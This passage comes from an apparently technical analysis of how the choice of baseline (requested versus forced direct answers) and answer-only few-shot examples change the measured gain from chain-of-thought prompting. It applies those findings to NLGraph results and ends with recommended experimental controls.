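The baseline made a large difference to the measured gain for Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba. Ariel and colleagues ran it with its reasoning mode off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, chain-of-thought prompting gained 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 over forced ones. The model's requested answers were long on 79% of these questions, and all 80 of its long mathematics answers that the judge read contained a reasoning step.

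A simple formula connects the two gains. Let C, R and F be accuracy with chain of thought, requested answers and forced answers. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

R = wC + (1 − w)F

and the gain over requested answers is

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, this gives 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) = 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. Most of the difference between the two gains therefore comes from reasoning the model does without being asked.

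The formula is approximate. In the panel, long requested answers scored 9 points below chain-of-thought answers to the same MATH-500 questions. The formula also assumes that written steps help equally on questions that a model answers briefly and those it answers at length. It failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia, because the answers are often names that run past 16 tokens without any reasoning.

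Reasoning that a model does without being asked can also create a ceiling effect. On the 100 MATH-500 questions it shared with the panel, Qwen4-Max scored 83.9% with forced answers, 95.5% with requested answers and 98.9% with chain of thought. Anyone who saw only the last two figures might conclude that the model hardly needs written steps on these questions.

In about one in five pairs of models in the panel, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more. Six larger models showed similar disagreements between baselines. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B gained 38.8 points when the baseline requested an answer and 60.6 points when it forced one. Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model that almost never reasoned on GSM8K without being asked, gained about 40 points over either baseline.

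The baseline also affects the claim that chain of thought matters less for better models. On MATH-500, the gain over forced answers rose steeply with a model's direct accuracy, while the gain over requested answers hardly rose. Some of the small gains in the Wharton report may therefore come from reasoning in the baseline. The difference between kinds of task depended less on the baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought helped symbolic tasks more than language tasks, by 14.5 points when measured against requested answers and 18.2 points against forced ones, in line with Sprague and colleagues' survey.

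### More unasked reasoning on harder questions

Models reasoned without being asked more often when a question was harder. Ariel and colleagues rated a question's difficulty for each model by the percentage of the other models' forced answers that were wrong. On both mathematics sets, the odds that a model would answer at length rose by about 11% for each additional 10 percentage points of difficulty. The odds rose with difficulty for 23 of 28 models on GSM8K and 22 of 29 on MATH-500.

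This can shrink the measured gain even if written steps help just as much on hard questions. Suppose that chain of thought always gains 40 points over forced answers, and that w is 43% on the easier questions. On questions 50 points harder, the odds of a long answer are 1.11⁵, or about 1.69, times as high, which raises w to 56%. The gain over requested answers then falls from 40 × 0.57 = 22.8 points to 40 × 0.44 = 17.6.

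The effect is real but moderate, at least at this panel's average rate. A 5-point drop across half of the difficulty scale is much smaller than the 29-point drop on NLGraph's shortest-path problems.

### Examples that stop unasked reasoning

The baseline also determined whether few-shot prompting seemed to help. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions, with only their answers, before each test question. This lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points when answers were requested and raised it by 2.87 points when they were forced.

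The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning unasked, cutting w from 43.7% to 4.0%. With requested answers, the models lost that reasoning, and whatever they learned from the examples didn't make up for it. With forced answers, they couldn't reason even without the examples, so the 2.87 points are a better estimate of what the examples added. The effect of the examples tended to change sign in the models whose w fell most.

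Answer-only examples are therefore useful in a baseline for chain-of-thought prompting, because they mostly stop the model from writing out its reasoning. But for the same reason, they can score lower than a zero-shot prompt, which can make it look as if giving examples is itself harmful.

On BIG-Bench Hard, the examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 21.72 points when only boxed answers counted, mostly by teaching the models to box their answers. When the researchers also accepted correct answers in other formats, the gain was 1.42 points.

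### How much this could explain in NLGraph

Applying these results to NLGraph is an inference, because Ariel and colleagues tested neither graph problems nor text-davinci-003. A few BIG-Bench Hard tasks come in versions with three, five and seven objects, but the study mainly compares different models rather than different sizes of the same task.

NLGraph's few-shot baseline used answer-only examples. Examples of this kind reduced w to 4% on GSM8K. If they also reduced it to 4% on text-davinci-003, the correction would raise the gain from written steps on hard shortest-path problems from 3.5 points to 3.5 / 0.96 = 3.6 points.

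Even if the examples didn't work that well, unasked reasoning can't explain the whole decline, as long as it only raises the baseline. The gain over forced answers would then be at least 32.8 points on easy graphs, which is the gain measured over few-shot prompting. On hard graphs it could be at most 29.5 points, because chain of thought itself scored only 29.5%. The decline would be that small only if forced answers on hard graphs were always wrong, about 88% of the few-shot replies there contained reasoning (by the formula above), and none of the few-shot replies on easy graphs did. The main cause of the decline was the fall in chain-of-thought accuracy, which reasoning in the baseline doesn't affect.

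The cycle task supports this explanation even less. Under the formula, unasked reasoning can shrink a positive gain toward zero but can't make it negative, and the gain was negative on medium and hard graphs. Unasked reasoning also can't explain why the gain from answer-only examples over zero-shot prompting shrank on that task, because the zero-shot accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured never rose.

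On Hamilton path and bipartite matching, answer-only examples lowered accuracy compared with zero-shot prompting, so it seems more plausible there that the examples suppressed reasoning that the zero-shot prompt allowed, as on GSM8K. But on Hamilton path, zero-shot prompting also beat "Let's think step by step" and examples with written steps. If zero-shot prompting had done better because it allowed reasoning, those prompts should have done well too.

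Li and Cui may have found almost no gain from written steps with GPT-4.1-mini because the model was already reasoning without being asked. But their few-shot examples contained only answers, and such examples usually stopped unasked reasoning in Ariel and colleagues' panel. The lengths of the few-shot replies would help show whether GPT-4.1-mini was reasoning.

Comparisons between tasks are more likely to be distorted than comparisons between sizes of one task. With built-in reasoning off or at its lowest setting, Lei and colleagues found explicit reasoning in 5% of replies to yes-or-no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and nearly all replies to open-ended ones. The format itself made a difference, since Qwen3-32B reasoned in 37% of its replies to mathematics questions rewritten in yes-or-no form and 90% of its replies to the open-ended versions. A modern model asked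 for direct answers would therefore probably reason less on yes-or-no questions about connectivity and cycles than on open-ended questions about shortest paths. Written steps could then seem to help less with shortest paths even if they were just as useful.

### Controls for a sound test

To test whether the gain shrinks with problem size, a researcher should generate one kind of problem, vary one measure of size at a time, and cover a range wide enough to detect a rise as well as a fall. Each size needs many problems. With N problems per size and independent errors, the standard error of a change in the gain between two sizes is at most about 1/√N, or 7 percentage points for 200 problems and 3 for 1,000. Using the same problems in both conditions usually reduces the standard error.

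At every size, the test should include both requested and forced answers and report w, and someone should read a sample of the long replies. An average w for the whole test isn't enough, because w could rise with size and make the gain shrink by itself. The test also needs several wordings of the request. On GSM8K, rewording that one sentence reversed which of two models gained more in 13% of pairs with requested answers, but in only 1% with forced ones. Reasoning models are a further problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off in their current flagship models.

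The 16-token limit doesn't suit every algorithmic task. A Hamilton path through 20 towns takes more than 16 tokens to write even without any reasoning, so a forced answer would be cut off and w would be meaningless. In Tower of Hanoi, every move in the answer is also a step of the solution, so a direct answer hardly differs from written steps. A researcher could avoid both problems by asking for a short answer, such as the length of the shortest path or the disk that moves on move 300.

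The few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts should also use the same solved problems and differ only in whether they show the steps, with a zero-shot prompt as a third condition. The test should include at least one procedure whose length grows slowly with problem size, so that the effect of a poor procedure isn't mistaken for a general failure of written steps. For shortest-path problems, this means comparing examples that follow Dijkstra's algorithm with examples that list every path.

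Token limits can also lower reasoning scores. In eight models with a switchable reasoning mode, built-in reasoning scored 84.6% on GSM8K, below the 95.5% for chain-of-thought prompting, partly because 11.4% of the responses hit a limit of 30,720 tokens. Researchers should report such cut-off answers separately from wrong ones. Sprague and colleagues point out that chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, which can inflate its measured gain. They suggest giving both the same amount, for example by combining answers from several direct prompts.

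Grading should accept a correct answer in any clear format, and any correct path when several are equally short. When Ariel and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the larger models they tested, for direct answers on GSM8K, it usually left out the required box. Strict grading put its direct-answer accuracy at 11.4% and its gain from chain of thought at 85.4 points. Accepting answers without the box raised this accuracy to 40.2% and reduced the gain to 56.8 points.
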